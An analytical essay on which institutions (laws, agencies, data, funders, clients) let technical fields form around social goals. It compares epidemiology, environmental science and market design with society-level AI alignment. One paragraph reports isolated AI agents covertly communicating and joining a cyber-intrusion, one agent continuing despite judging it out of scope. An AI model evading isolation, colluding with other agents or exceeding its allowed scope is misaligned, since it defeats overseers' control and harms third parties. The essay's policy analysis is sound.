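# Institutional conditions that let technical fields form around social goals

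## What the question asks, and the three fields compared

A social goal is an outcome that people want for a whole population and that no person or firm can secure alone, such as fewer deaths from disease, clean air, or a fair way of assigning children to schools. Some social goals have acquired a technical field: a community with shared problems, accepted methods, training, jobs and places to publish, whose members can judge one another's work. Epidemiology, the study of how disease and death vary across populations, formed around the goal of fewer deaths, and environmental science around the goal of cleaner surroundings. Market design, the branch of economics that writes and tests rules for auctions, matching systems and other ways of allocating things, serves the goal of making allocations fairer or more efficient. Researchers have recently proposed another social goal, keeping the combined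 effect of AI systems on society in line with human interests. This goal has papers and advocates but does not yet have a settled field.

Wide agreement on a goal is clearly not enough to produce a field that reaches it. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, compared two goals that hardly anyone opposes, treating disease and educating children. Medicine learned to prevent or cure many diseases that once killed or crippled people, while methods of educating children improved little. A difference in public support cannot explain the gap, since both goals have it, and neither can a lack of researchers, since education has many departments, degrees and journals. Forming a field is therefore separate from reaching its goal, and most of what follows concerns how fields form.

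### What counts as a technical field

*What are Academic Disciplines?* (Krishnan, 2009) lists six marks of a discipline: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge about it, organising theories, a terminology, research methods, and an institutional form such as university departments and professional associations. An article from the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) puts the institutional and organisational features first.

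A technical field can be smaller than a discipline (market design sits inside economics), but an outsider can look for it in much the same way. In a field, practitioners would agree on a list of open problems, and two of them who had never met would apply similar methods to the same data. Universities teach those methods, and employers advertise for people who know them. Journals or conferences have reviewers who can tell good work from bad. Having such reviewers is the sign that deserves the most weight, because a funder can start a journal within a year, but a pool of reviewers who agree on what counts as an error takes much longer to develop.

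### Alignment with an operator and alignment with a society

Intent alignment means making an AI system do what its operator or user intends. Society-level AI alignment means keeping the combined effect of many AI systems, and of the institutions using them, in line with human interests. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a Centre for Economic Policy Research discussion paper, draws a similar distinction between "direct" alignment, which concerns only the operator's goals regardless of effects on third parties, and "social" alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

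Korinek and Balwit give one example of direct alignment failing and one of social alignment failing. In the first, Ted writes a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants to avoid racial bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and discriminates anyway. Direct alignment failed because the program did not do what Ted wanted. In the second, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The model did what Mark wanted but harmed other people, so social alignment failed.

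Ted may have misjudged his own goal, conveyed it badly, or built a system that turns the right goal into the wrong actions, and each of these problems has technical remedies. Mark's model has no bug to fix. Korinek and Balwit treat its effect as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision, and look to social norms, laws, markets and technical architecture to correct it. They concede that ideal social alignment is unattainable in practice. Only a partial ranking of outcomes remains, which settles some choices and leaves others open.

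Society-level alignment is broader still, because it covers many systems at once. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned as a whole. In one experiment Großmann reviews, organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. As Großmann acknowledges, none of the experiments reviewed established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from their interaction.

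A real incident has the same ambiguity. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during internal cybersecurity evaluations found a way to communicate in July 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a collective failure, since coordination gave the group abilities that isolated agents probably lacked. It was also a failure of intent alignment, since one agent called the attack "outside intended scope" in a message that Großmann quotes, but went on because its peers were doing it.

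The case for worrying about society as a whole does not depend on disobedient agents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
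2. Two things hold them to it: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the dependence of all these systems on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thought, both of these weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, since wealth can buy political influence and political influence can produce wealth.
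6. Enough drift in several systems together would leave people unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps for good.

The second and third steps are easiest to see in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and payment for labour about 60 percent, so firms depend on people both as buyers and as workers. If AI labour replaces human labour, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would only shift the problem to the state. The state would depend less on its citizens' cooperation for tax revenue, and distributing AI-generated wealth would give it leverage over them.

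Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out how people react. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and they show a society drifting to catastrophe without serious opposition, unlike what happened in earlier technological upheavals. The objection is fair and should lower confidence in any smooth path from here to disempowerment, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. People who wanted to resist would still need to know where they were losing influence and how fast.

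Others start from the institutions. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, a 2026 essay by Weyl, Evans and White in *Noema*, uses the term "reverse alignment" for building and redesigning institutions, norms and skills so that a society can use AI safely and share the gains. It names twelve areas for this work, including identity systems, privacy, courts, education and support for workers who change jobs. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need people, whereas Weyl and colleagues worry that institutions will be too slow to absorb AI, so that productivity rises without prosperity, output grows faster than people's ability to check it, and states gain power without new restraints.

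The subject has other names too. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to simultaneously align AI systems and institutions with what people value. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) focuses on the organisational decisions behind alignment methods. Kulveit and colleagues also use the term "ecosystem alignment". A subject with this many names lacks one of the marks of a discipline on Krishnan's list.

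Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, found three ideals behind the phrase "AI alignment": reliable performance of tasks, avoidance of harmful social trends, and avoidance of a takeover by AI. The same intervention can serve one ideal and damage another. Training a model to make fewer false statements may reduce misinformation, but researchers worried about takeover may oppose any gain in competence that comes without specific countermeasures. A field has to settle which problems it shares, and in AI alignment that choice depends partly on which outcomes people fear most.

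### The technical work proposed so far

Some of the proposals are concrete enough to test. Kulveit and colleagues first suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the share of widely consumed culture that humans create, and the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can follow it. Good indicators are hard to choose, because some important kinds of influence are hard to measure and an indicator can lose its meaning once officials treat it as a target.

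Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, show what a working indicator might look like. They rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for the risk that users would come away with distorted beliefs, hand moral judgements to the assistant, or let it take over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values. Severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe category, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave higher than average approval to conversations with moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, these also seemed to grow more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who submits feedback could produce the same trend. The study measures risks to individuals within single conversations, so measuring influence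 over an economy or a state, the subject of gradual disempowerment, would need other instruments.

Simulation would allow experiments that nobody could run on a real society. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, in which more than 10,000 agents travel, work and spend in a simulated city. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, drive the agents. Another system, OASIS, supports up to a million agents. To reach that size, it leaves many agents idle at any moment and handles some actions without a language model.

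A much smaller simulation, in *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), gives clearer evidence. Four AI buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four AI sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Three trades are worth making, with gains of 70, 45 and 5, or 120 in all. Chupilkin varied the trading rules and kept the values, costs and instructions fixed. In a call market, which matches the highest sealed bids with the lowest sealed asks, the agents captured 88.6 percent of the possible gains, compared with 56.4 percent when they were paired at random to bargain. The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers received 83.7 percent of the realised gains when sellers posted prices, and 14.3 percent when buyers posted them.

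The experiment used only eight traders and one set of values, so it cannot provide estimates for a real economy. Results also varied by model. Google's Gemini captured all possible gains in the call market but only 35.2 percent in a continuous auction, where traders arrive in random order and can accept standing offers. Even so, the experiment supports the premise, necessary for society-level work, that a collective outcome depends on the rules as well as on the agents.

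Törnberg wants to make such comparisons a research programme. Researchers would place matched populations of agents under different institutions, then measure what each achieves and whether it keeps to human purposes. Törnberg offers seven principles as hypotheses to test: reciprocal contribution, accountable authority, separation of functions, independent perspectives, criticism and correction, human direction, and adaptation. In a scientific journal run by AI agents, for example, reciprocity might mean that the agents' operators earn credits by reviewing and use them to submit papers. Törnberg warns that these credits can encourage superficial reviews or collusion.

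Theory is less advanced. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with Claude, Kulveit argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical formalism for agents made up of other agents, such as firms and states. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) supplies part of one. It represents each agent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, where a higher probability also means a stronger preference. A group forms its own distribution P by multiplying the members' probabilities, each raised to a weight, and rescaling the results to sum to one. A member gains from joining if the expected value of log Pᵢ is higher under P than under Pᵢ.

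Suppose that two agents each give 80 percent to a compromise, while one gives 19 percent to outcome A and 1 percent to B, and the other does the reverse. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights gives the compromise about 90 percent and A and B about 5 percent each. Each agent's expected score rises from about −0.54 to −0.51, because multiplication shrinks the probability of any outcome that either agent strongly disfavours. Averaging would lower each score to about −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never leave every member better off. Multiplication can, but only when there are at least three possible outcomes, and for some sets of agents no choice of weights works. They developed the model for components inside a neural network. Its agents do not bargain or change their minds, so it is far from a theory of citizens and states.

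### Five conditions

Proposals like these can give a field problems and methods, but it needs outside support to get jobs, courses and experienced reviewers. The history of the three older fields suggests five sources of that support.

A legal mandate is a law that requires someone to measure, decide or justify something connected with a social goal, and so creates a question that somebody has to answer.

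A dedicated agency is a standing public or private body that exists to pursue the social goal and employs people who can use research. It gives researchers a regular user for their results.

Data infrastructure means continuous records of a known population, kept in standard categories, that outside researchers can use. It supplies observations and lets one group check another's findings.

Funders supply time and people. They can pay for training, and for work that has no immediate buyer.

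A paying client buys a technical answer because it faces a decision, a rule or a dispute. Clients supply demand, often with a deadline.

Any of these may arise for reasons unrelated to research. A field-builder, by contrast, is a funder, organiser or institution that deliberately tries to make a field grow. Support also carries a risk of capture, in which research shifts towards the interests of those who fund it, or regulation towards the interests of those it regulates.

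### Epidemiology, environmental science and market design

Epidemiology took shape in the nineteenth century around the goal of reducing deaths. England and Wales began civil registration of deaths in 1837, which gave investigators an ongoing record of who died, where and of what. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among South London households supplied by two water companies. One company drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames, and in the first weeks of the epidemic its customers died of cholera at more than eight times the rate of the other company's. By the 1950s epidemiologists were using similar comparisons to link smoking with lung cancer. The field's typical product is still a comparison of how often people with and without some exposure fall ill or die.

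Environmental science, whose goal is clean air, water and land, drew on the much older fields of chemistry, ecology and meteorology. It became a large employer around 1970, when the United States created its Environmental Protection Agency and Congress passed laws that called for pollution standards and advance assessment of major federal projects. A typical product is an estimate of how much harm a pollutant does at a given concentration, which a regulator can turn into a legal limit.

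Market design aims at allocations that are fair, efficient or both. Its central theory dates from 1962, when David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure for matching students with colleges. Each student applies to a first choice, and each college provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, and this repeats until there are no more applications to make. In the final matching, no student and college would both prefer each other to what they have. Practical commissions became more common in the 1990s, when economists helped design US radio spectrum auctions and revise the national system that matches new doctors with hospitals. School choice and kidney exchange followed in the 2000s. The field typically produces a rulebook or an algorithm that an organisation can use. Edelman and colleagues count school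 choice and kidney exchange among systems that reduce values to preferences. A matching algorithm uses the rankings that people submit and has no information about the reasons for them, which matters to anyone who would take market design as a model for society-level alignment.

Epidemiology grew from state records, environmental science from regulation and market design from commissions. Because their origins differed, a condition common to all three is less likely to be an accident of one field's history. However, all three fields succeeded, so comparing them cannot show that a field would have failed to form without that condition.

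## Laws that turn a social goal into technical questions

A law that sets a goal such as clean air can require an official to determine how much soot is too much. Typically, the law states the goal in general terms, sets a deadline for the official to decide what it requires, and allows people who dislike the decision to challenge it in court. The official then needs a method that will withstand scrutiny by the challengers' experts, and the challengers need experts to scrutinize it. Both sides therefore have reason to pay for research on a question that might otherwise have remained a matter of opinion.

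Legal mandates differ in how much they demand. The lightest is a duty to record, such as the Registration Act of 1836 created for deaths in England and Wales. A duty to assess requires someone to work out the likely effects of a decision before making it, but leaves them free to go ahead whatever the assessment finds. A duty to set a standard requires an official to choose a limit or a rule and defend it. This creates the most work for researchers, because firms that have to meet a limit will want to know why it was set at, for example, 9 rather than 10.

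### The Clean Air Act cycle

The US Clean Air Act requires states to monitor their air and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to assess the science and set national limits. Since 1977 it has also required the EPA to review the science and the limits every five years.

The cycle begins under section 108 (*Air quality criteria and control techniques* in the U.S. Code), which requires the head of the EPA to list pollutants that come from many different sources and may endanger public health or welfare. Within 12 months of listing a pollutant, the EPA must issue "criteria", a review of the pollutant's effects that reflects "the latest scientific knowledge".

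The EPA once tried to keep lead off its list of air pollutants. It conceded that lead was harmful and widespread, but argued that listing was optional and that it could control lead by regulating fuel instead. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued, and in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Russell Train* (1976), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order to list lead. The judges held that controls on individual sources supplement a limit on lead in the air and cannot replace it. They added in a footnote that gaps in the science did not excuse delay, since Congress expected the agency to act on the best information it had. Scientists therefore faced a deadline on a question they had only partly answered.

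After the EPA reviews the science, it consults an outside committee, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). Under Section 109, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 7409*, CASAC must have seven members, including a physician, a representative of state air pollution agencies, and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. CASAC recommends changes to the limits. It must also identify gaps in knowledge and describe the research needed to fill them, so the law provides for a list of open problems, which is one of the marks of a technical field.

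The administrator then sets a limit that is "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the Act bars the administrator from considering cost at this stage. This makes health research unusually central to the decision, and a company whose real objection is the expense has to attack the health studies instead.

The US limit on fine particles (PM2.5), which are less than 2.5 micrometres across, shows how a legal phrase becomes a dispute about method. There is no known concentration below which these particles are harmless, so regulators cannot set the limit by finding where harm begins. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears challenges to national air standards, describes how two administrators chose a limit. In 2020, one gave weight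 to the average of the mean concentrations reported in US studies, 13.5 micrograms per cubic metre, and kept the annual limit at 12. In 2024, a successor looked at the lowest mean in the key studies, 9.3, and cut the limit to 9.

New evidence accounts for part of the change, since the study with the 9.3 figure appeared after the earlier review. The rule for turning studies into a limit also mattered, because one low result can determine a minimum but barely changes an average. Scientific evidence could not determine which rule the administrators should use, because the choice depends on how much protection a "margin of safety" should give, and to whom. The 2024 rule favoured people living where concentrations are highest.

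Industry groups and several states sued over the new limit. After a change of government the EPA joined them, and in November 2025 it asked the court to strike down its own rule. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit of 9 in June 2026. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, describes the ruling as a refusal to let the government drop a standard without a new rulemaking. Judges defer heavily to the EPA on scientific data, but they check that it considered the relevant factors and explained its reasoning. An administrator who departs from CASAC's advice in any important respect must also give reasons. Well-documented methods are therefore legally useful, even to officials who would have preferred a different answer.

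The D.C. Circuit called the five-year review "an action-forcing device" to stop standards from falling too far behind the evidence. Because each review reopens the question, a study finished too late for one decision can still affect the next.

The first PM2.5 limits, set in 1997, also led to research funding. The limits rested largely on epidemiological studies that linked particles with early death, asthma and other illness. According to the National Research Council's *Research Priorities for Airborne Particulate Matter* (1998), the biological basis of most of these links was "essentially unknown". Congress responded with $49.6 million for particle research in the 1998 budget, nearly twice what the EPA had requested, and called for an independent research plan. A committee of 20 experts chose ten priorities and laid out 13 years of work, timed to inform the reviews due in 2002 and 2012.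 The topics included how readings at outdoor monitors relate to what people breathe, which components of the particles cause harm, how they cause it, and which people are most susceptible. The resulting programme, described on an archived EPA page, coordinated the agency's own scientists with universities, the National Institutes of Health and the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation.

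This is good evidence that a standard can generate research. The limit came first, the money followed within months, and the plan addressed the weaknesses that critics could exploit at the next review. It is weaker evidence that a law can create a field from nothing, because the studies behind the 1997 limit already existed. Studies also existed before Congress wrote the Act in 1970. By then the government had already issued criteria for five pollutants, according to a Senate report that the Second Circuit quoted.

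The law also pulled research towards what regulators needed to measure. The EPA planned to spend more on a monitoring network for PM2.5 than on all its particle research combined. The National Research Council warned that the network would show whether an area met the limit but might be of little use to health research. Most of the monitors would weigh the particles without recording enough about their composition, and the standard sampler would probably lose some of the material that evaporates easily. Only about 3 percent of the particle research budget went to finding out which components were biologically important, which the council considered far too little. A field can end up studying the indicator named in a law even when researchers suspect that something else causes the harm.

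Legal deadlines need enforcement. In July 2026 a federal court found that the EPA had broken the Clean Air Act by failing to identify on time the areas that exceed the new soot limit (Silva, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*, 2026). The agency now has until 6 February 2027 to identify them (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). The limit itself is still in dispute. In August business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA's Air Rule*, 2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's petition contests both the EPA's power to revise a standard early and the bar on considering costs when it does so.

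The committee is the part of the cycle most exposed to political pressure. A lawyer writing in Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC* called consistency with CASAC's recommendations both necessary and sufficient for a standard to survive in court. If that is even roughly right, every administration has a reason to choose the committee's members carefully. President Biden's EPA dismissed the committee it inherited and appointed a new one, although two earlier members returned (The Hill, *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*). In January 2025 the Trump administration again dismissed all the members (Reilly 2025, *EPA fires science advisers*).

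The new members include employees of a steelmaker and a carbon products company, and two state officials who the EPA said would give states a stronger voice (EPA, *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members*, 2026). *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that none of them is an academic researcher, though academics usually fill most of the seats. *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have begun to reassemble former advisers outside the agency.

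Appointments do not decide everything. Only two people served on the committee for both the 2020 and the 2024 limits, and one of them first supported keeping the limit at 12, then judged it inadequate when newer studies were available.

### Impact statements and the courts

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, a federal agency must write a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a power station. The agency may still choose the most damaging option once it has examined the consequences.

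In the Act, Congress instructed agencies to develop methods for taking account of environmental values that are "presently unquantified", which meant inventing techniques that did not yet exist. It also called for the combined use of natural and social sciences in planning. Both provisions would have had little effect if agencies could have treated the statement as a formality, as some did at first.

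The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, included environmental reports in its licensing files, but its hearing boards did not have to consider them unless someone objected. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the Commission. In 1971, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had to weigh environmental harms itself at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected. The judges said they would enforce the procedure strictly but would rarely overturn the agency's final decision.

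After this ruling, a poor statement could stop a project, so agencies had a reason to employ ecologists and hydrologists, and opponents had a reason to look for mistakes. However, the incentive was to cover every subject a judge might ask about rather than to predict accurately. NEPA has no equivalent of the five-year review and doesn't require anyone to return to a finished dam or highway to check whether the forecast was right, so a law of this type probably creates jobs for specialists more reliably than it builds knowledge.

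The Supreme Court weakened the incentive in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a planned railway of about 88 miles that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found it inadequate, partly because it had not fully examined the extra drilling and refining that could result. The Supreme Court reversed, telling judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of a statement. It also held that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate.

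There is a reasonable case for the ruling, since an agency with no power over refineries can do little with a study of refinery pollution, and long reviews delay useful projects. But the ruling also means the law no longer requires agencies to study effects that build up across many separate decisions, and those effects are the main concern of society-level AI alignment. An impact-statement law for AI that copied NEPA's wording could leave them out too. To prevent that, its drafters would have to write cumulative effects into the text and assign a body to assess them.

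### Four goals and one auction

Section 309(j) of the US Communications Act, added in August 1993, allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction radio spectrum licences. Earlier methods of assigning licences had worked badly. Hearings to compare applicants took years, and the lotteries that replaced them attracted nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences, according to McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie in *The Greatest Auction in History*.

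Congress gave the FCC one year to start and four goals to pursue:

- rapid deployment of new technologies and services, including in rural areas
- economic opportunity and competition, with licences going to a wide variety of applicants, including small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minority groups
- recovery for the public of part of the value of the spectrum
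- efficient and intensive use of the spectrum

The FCC had no experience with auctions. Before August 1994, it had to publish a proposal, take comments and replies, choose rules that would survive a court challenge and have software built. It opened the first auction on 25 July. The tight deadline favoured new ideas. McAfee and colleagues note that the agency had no established auction method to defend, so every design was open for discussion.

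One choice was whether to sell the licences one after another or all at once. Suppose a bidder would pay $1 for either of two licences alone but $3 for the pair, because together they cover a continuous area. If the licences are sold one at a time, the bidder might pay $2 for the first, hoping to get the second for $1. If the price of the second then rises, it still makes sense to pay up to $2, because the second licence raises the value of what the bidder holds from $1 to $3. The bidder could end up paying $4 for a pair worth $3. Economists call this the exposure problem. The FCC chose to sell many licences simultaneously over repeated rounds. Bidders can then watch all the prices as they bid, which reduces the risk of overpaying but does not remove it.

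Economists could analyse this choice because they have a precise definition of efficiency, in which each licence goes to whoever values it most. They have no comparable theory of how many licences small firms should hold. Edward Nik-Khah, a historian of economics, accuses the FCC of reducing Congress's four goals to efficiency alone. The FCC's reasoning in a 1994 order gives this accusation some support. The agency argued that a company able to introduce services quickly would value a licence more highly, so selling to the highest bidder would promote rapid deployment as well as efficient use. If that is always true, the two goals are the same in practice. But it isn't true when a company values a licence because it would keep a competitor out of the market.

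The economists reply that efficiency was on the list Congress wrote, and that they also designed for simplicity, revenue and diversity. McAfee and colleagues defend revenue, arguing that it allows lower taxes and is a sign that licences are going to the bidders who value them most, but concede that a monopolist can raise revenue by behaving inefficiently. For diversity, they prefer discounts on the bids of favoured groups to reserving licences for them, and the FCC used both. They also say that academic economists generally refused to argue for a client's interest where it conflicted with the public's. This claim deserves less weight than the others because McMillan had advised the FCC and McAfee had advised a bidder.

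Later events suggest that the remaining goals survived but were harder to design for. The FCC reserved a set of licences for smaller firms and let them pay in instalments, an option it stopped offering in 1997. NextWave, the largest winner in the 1996 sale of these licences, bid about $4.7 billion, filed for bankruptcy in 1998, and fought the FCC over the licences up to the Supreme Court, which ruled in its favour in 2003. The attempt to spread ownership delayed the rapid deployment that Congress also wanted.

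Nik-Khah's charge is therefore too strong if it means that the other goals vanished, but it is right about which goal organised the technical work. Market design grew around the part of the law that economists could define exactly. This narrow focus helped it become a field, because designers could compare their results on the same scale. The public bore any losses on the other three goals. Anyone drafting a law about AI's effects on society can expect researchers to focus on its most measurable clause too.

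### What AI laws oblige anyone to decide

AI now has mandates of its own. The table compares five laws by who must act and what kind of harm counts.

| Law | Who must act | Effects that count | Must anyone decide about diffuse effects on society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on "systemic risk" | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Serious effects on health, safety, security, rights or "society as a whole" | In part: each developer, about its own model |
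| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Illegal content, and harm to rights, civic discourse, elections, public health and well-being | Yes, every year, but each company about its own service |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | No |
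| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Catastrophic harm, in terms close to California's | No |
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Federal research agencies | AI's effects on the workforce, among other research topics | Once, through a commissioned study |

The EU AI Act comes closer to society-level alignment than its reputation as a product safety law suggests. Its definition of systemic risk covers effects on "society as a whole", which could include a gradual loss of human influence. But the risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition therefore does not easily cover harm that arises because thousands of organisations adopt ordinary systems at the same time.

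A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply. It requires them to always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. It also lists matters to consider when looking for other risks, including economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A developer could base a serious study of disempowerment on that list, or could consider the subject briefly and set it aside. Under the code, the developer proposes and justifies the level of risk it will accept. The Commission can demand information and impose fines, but it has no duty to publish a limit for society as a whole, whereas the EPA must publish limits for air pollution.

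Article 34 of the Digital Services Act imposes the most direct duty concerning diffuse effects. It requires large platforms to assess at least once a year how their design, algorithms and use might harm civic discourse and elections, and a separate article requires them to reduce the risks they find. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark's recommendation model increased polarisation, and he would have to examine that effect if his network were large enough. The companies must also pay for independent audits and publish their reports. A chatbot falls under these rules only if it is part of a designated platform or search engine, or if the Commission designates it as one.

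Article 34 does not define healthy civic discourse or set an indicator that every platform must report, so one company can count the posts it removed while another surveys its users. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own method, but they have much less evidence for judging whether one service damages public debate more than another. Platforms repeat the assessment every year, which resembles the Clean Air Act's recurring review, but without a shared indicator their reports do not form a series that researchers could analyse.

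The two state laws concern sudden disasters. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with making weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The harm must come from a "single incident", which almost certainly excludes gradual disempowerment because it happens over time. The law has a small review cycle in which, from 2027, a state department must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of the models and developers covered. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers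 to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

At the federal level, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 called for the National Academies to study AI's effects on the American workforce. The study produced a report, but the Act required neither a decision based on the findings nor another study five years later. In the five years after the Act, Congress added no continuing duty to assess AI's effects on society. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

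Apart from that one study, all these duties fall on companies and concern their own products. The 1970s dispute over lead helps to explain why that matters. A refinery can report accurately on its own petrol without knowing how much lead a city's children breathe, because exposure depends on all the traffic together. The Clean Air Act therefore limits the concentration of pollutants in shared air as well as emissions from particular sources. AI law has source rules but nothing comparable to a limit on shared air. Source rules still bring much of the practical benefit. Removing lead from petrol did more to clean the air than the lead standard did, but the standard made somebody responsible for measuring the lead from all sources.

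### An illustration: a standard for human influence over public decisions

The following example and its numbers are invented. It applies the steps of the Clean Air Act to one part of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over government decisions. Suppose a law orders a regulator to ensure, "with an adequate margin of safety", that people keep enough influence over public decisions to correct serious mistakes.

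The regulator needs an indicator of whether officials have any influence on decisions. Suppose an AI system at a welfare agency recommends an outcome for each of 100,000 claims a year, and an official signs every one. By the simplest measure, humans make 100 percent of the decisions. Testers also insert 400 recommendations with known errors and withdraw them before they affect a real claimant. Officials catch 120, or 30 percent. If the sample is random, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

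That figure could still mislead, because an official who rejected 30 percent of all recommendations at random would also catch 30 percent of the errors. The testers must therefore also count how often officials reject correct recommendations. If officials reject 10 percent of those, they are 20 percentage points more likely to reject a bad recommendation than a good one, and the regulator could use that gap to measure real judgement.

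The regulator must then set a threshold. Suppose five studies estimate the smallest gap at which an agency's mistakes still come to light before they do lasting damage, and their estimates are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 points. A regulator who averaged them, as the EPA's administrator did with soot studies in 2020, would set the threshold at 50. One who followed the 2024 administrator's approach and tried to protect people in the worst-placed agency would start at 60 and might add a margin to reach 65. The welfare agency fails under either rule, but an agency with a gap of 55 would pass only under the first.

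Someone other than the agency under test or the company that sold it the system should make that choice. The regulator would need a deadline and an outside committee required to publish its reasons and a list of missing research. Given the history of CASAC, the law might also stagger the members' terms so that no government could replace them all at once. Residents would need a right to sue over missed deadlines, because when millions of people each lose a little influence, no single person has much reason to hire a lawyer.

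Five years would be a long time between reviews of a standard for AI. It would be better to test yearly, hold a full scientific review at longer intervals, and let the regulator revise the limit early, a power the D.C. Circuit upheld for soot. The regulator would also have to add up results across agencies that use different systems, because three separate test scores would understate the harm to a person wrongly refused by the welfare, housing and tax offices in the same month.

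Even a successful version would cover only individual decisions. Officials might catch every error in a benefit claim while AI systems drafted the rules on who qualifies, and measuring the systems' influence on those rules would need a separate indicator. The largest gap is in the evidence. When the Clean Air Act began, five studies had already set out criteria for five pollutants, but a regulator of human influence would have no agreed evidence linking a test score to harm. That is a reason to first require that the tests be run and the results published, and to set a limit once researchers have learned what the scores predict.

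## Agencies that employ experts and use their results

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review the science on soot, but this requirement accomplishes little without people who can read thousands of papers and judge which are sound. A dedicated agency employs such people permanently. Unlike a consultant hired for one decision, an agency scientist is usually still there for the next review and remembers why reviewers set aside a particular study last time. Agency staff also know which outside laboratory to commission when existing studies are not enough to answer the question.

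Agencies tend to specify the form they want results in. In its reviews of air pollutants, the EPA grades the evidence for each health effect on a five-level scale, from causal to unlikely to be causal. A university researcher who sees a link graded only "suggestive", the middle level, can work out what sort of study might raise the grade. William Farr's classification of causes of death similarly gave Victorian doctors a common format.

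Agencies need very different numbers of experts. The CDC has trained thousands, the EPA employed about 1,500 people in its research office, and the FCC relied on a few economists.

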